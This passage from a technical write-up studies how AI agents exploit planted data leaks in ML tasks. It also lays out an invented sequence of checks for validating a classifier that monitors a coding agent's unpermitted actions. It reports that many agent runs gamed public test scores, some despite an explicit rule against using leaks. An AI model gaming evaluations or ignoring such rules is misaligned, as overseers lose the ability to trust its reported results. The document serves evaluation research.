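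The second task has no identifier, but each public test record has four near copies in the training set with the same $y$, so a model can find the closest training record and copy its $y$. In the third task, the labels are coin flips, so no legitimate method has an expected accuracy above 50%. Agents can still raise the public score by trying many solutions and keeping the best. The smallest public test set has 20 records, and the best of 100 random guessers would typically get about 15 of them right.

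| Task | Could a surrogate show the leak? | Runs that exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared entities, with an identifier | Yes, if it can give each entity its own value | 82.5% |
| Near copies, without an identifier | No | 72.5% |
| Random labels | No | 16.3% |

Even in the first case, a tree with a few branches might miss the offsets, because they follow no order and the largest version has 20,000 entities. A model with a separate contribution for each identifier should show them clearly. Deleting the identifier still wouldn't remove the leak, because records from the same entity also have nearly identical features. The first task would then be very similar to the second.

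For the near copies, a surrogate would show only the legitimate weighted sum. The best clue would be that the surrogate predicted much worse than the black box. A search for close neighbours would find the copies immediately. For the random labels, a surrogate tested on fresh data would score about 50%. That would be a useful warning, but the surrogate couldn't show how an agent had got a higher score.

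The hidden set exposes all three leaks because it has new entities, no near copies and new coin flips. Among runs judged to have exploited a leak, the median drop in accuracy on the hidden set was 25 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points among the other runs. The language models that judged the runs could see the hidden scores, so this gap doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. A hidden set split at random from the same records would have had the same leaks, so it wouldn't have exposed them.

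Averaged over seven agents, 57.1% of runs exploited the planted leak. Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often, in 76.1% of its runs, and Kimi K2.5 least often, in 20.8%. Whether this is cheating is debatable for the first task, because using an entity's past values is sensible if the same entities will return, and the basic instructions didn't say that they wouldn't. But half of the runs included an explicit rule against relying on entity overlap, duplicates and other leaks, and 54.0% of those runs still exploited the leak, compared with 60.2% without the rule.

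The figure for random labels also depends on the definition of exploitation. Agents often used the test labels to choose between solutions, but the judges didn't count this as exploitation if the final solution showed no trace of it and scored near chance on the hidden set. In all 41 random-label runs that both judges considered exploitation, the evidence was in the record of the agent's attempts and wasn't directly visible in its final code, so a code reviewer also needs the logs.

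### An order of checks for one classifier

Imagine a classifier that monitors an AI coding agent. It takes a user's instructions and a record of one action, and raises an alarm if the instructions didn't permit the action. Its developers have 10,000 records from eight software projects, and half of the records are violations that they staged themselves. Ordinary cross-validation gives an AUC of 0.97. The results in this table are all invented:

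| Check | Result | What it would license | What it would not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | AUC 0.91 without the instructions | The actions alone reveal most of the labels | The classifier ignores the instructions |
| Readable surrogate | AUC 0.88 from a small tree that splits first on whether the file path contains "sandbox" | The path gives away many staged violations | The classifier uses the path |
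| Removal and retraining | AUC 0.96 without file paths | A high score doesn't require the path | The original classifier ignored the path, or the new one is sound |
| Group hold-out | AUC 0.82 with whole projects held out | 0.97 is too high for a claim about new projects | A particular cue caused the drop |
| Paired edits | Changing only the path cancels 4% of correct alarms; changing the instructions to permit the action cancels 40% | On these records, the classifier depends little on the path and too little on the instructions | The same percentages apply to other records |
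| Code review | The developers reworded some records to make extra ones before splitting; splitting first lowers 0.97 to 0.93 | This mistake inflated the original score | The code has no other mistakes |

The partial-input baseline comes first because it takes little compute and shows whether there is a cue worth looking for. If it had scored near 0.5, the actions alone would have revealed little, but the developers would still have needed a second baseline with only the instructions. The surrogate then suggests what the cue might be. The path is meaningful only to someone who knows that the developers staged violations in a sandbox.

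An AUC of 0.96 after removing the path and retraining could mean that the path never mattered, or that other signs of staging took its place. The paired edits help separate these possibilities by testing the original classifier directly. They need a control, such as a trivial layout change, and someone must check that each edited instruction really permits the action. If it does, every alarm should disappear, so cancelling only 40% of them is a serious failure, whatever the AUC.

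Group hold-out gives the most useful score here, but it can't remove a cue that all eight projects share. Fomin's detector fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when whole datasets were held out of training, and even that score could have benefited from patterns common to the remaining datasets. In the imaginary case, the developers staged the violations in every project, so 0.82 could still be too high for real violations. The reworded records don't inflate that score, because each copy stays in the same project as its original.

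Code review comes last because a thorough one takes more expert time than the other checks. An automated scan and a duplicate search take little enough effort to run at the start, and a search for near copies might have found the reworded records before anyone trained a model. After all six checks, the developers could claim an AUC of about 0.82 for staged violations in similar new projects. To claim that the classifier catches real violations, they would need records of real ones, preferably from a project that was not used to build the dataset.
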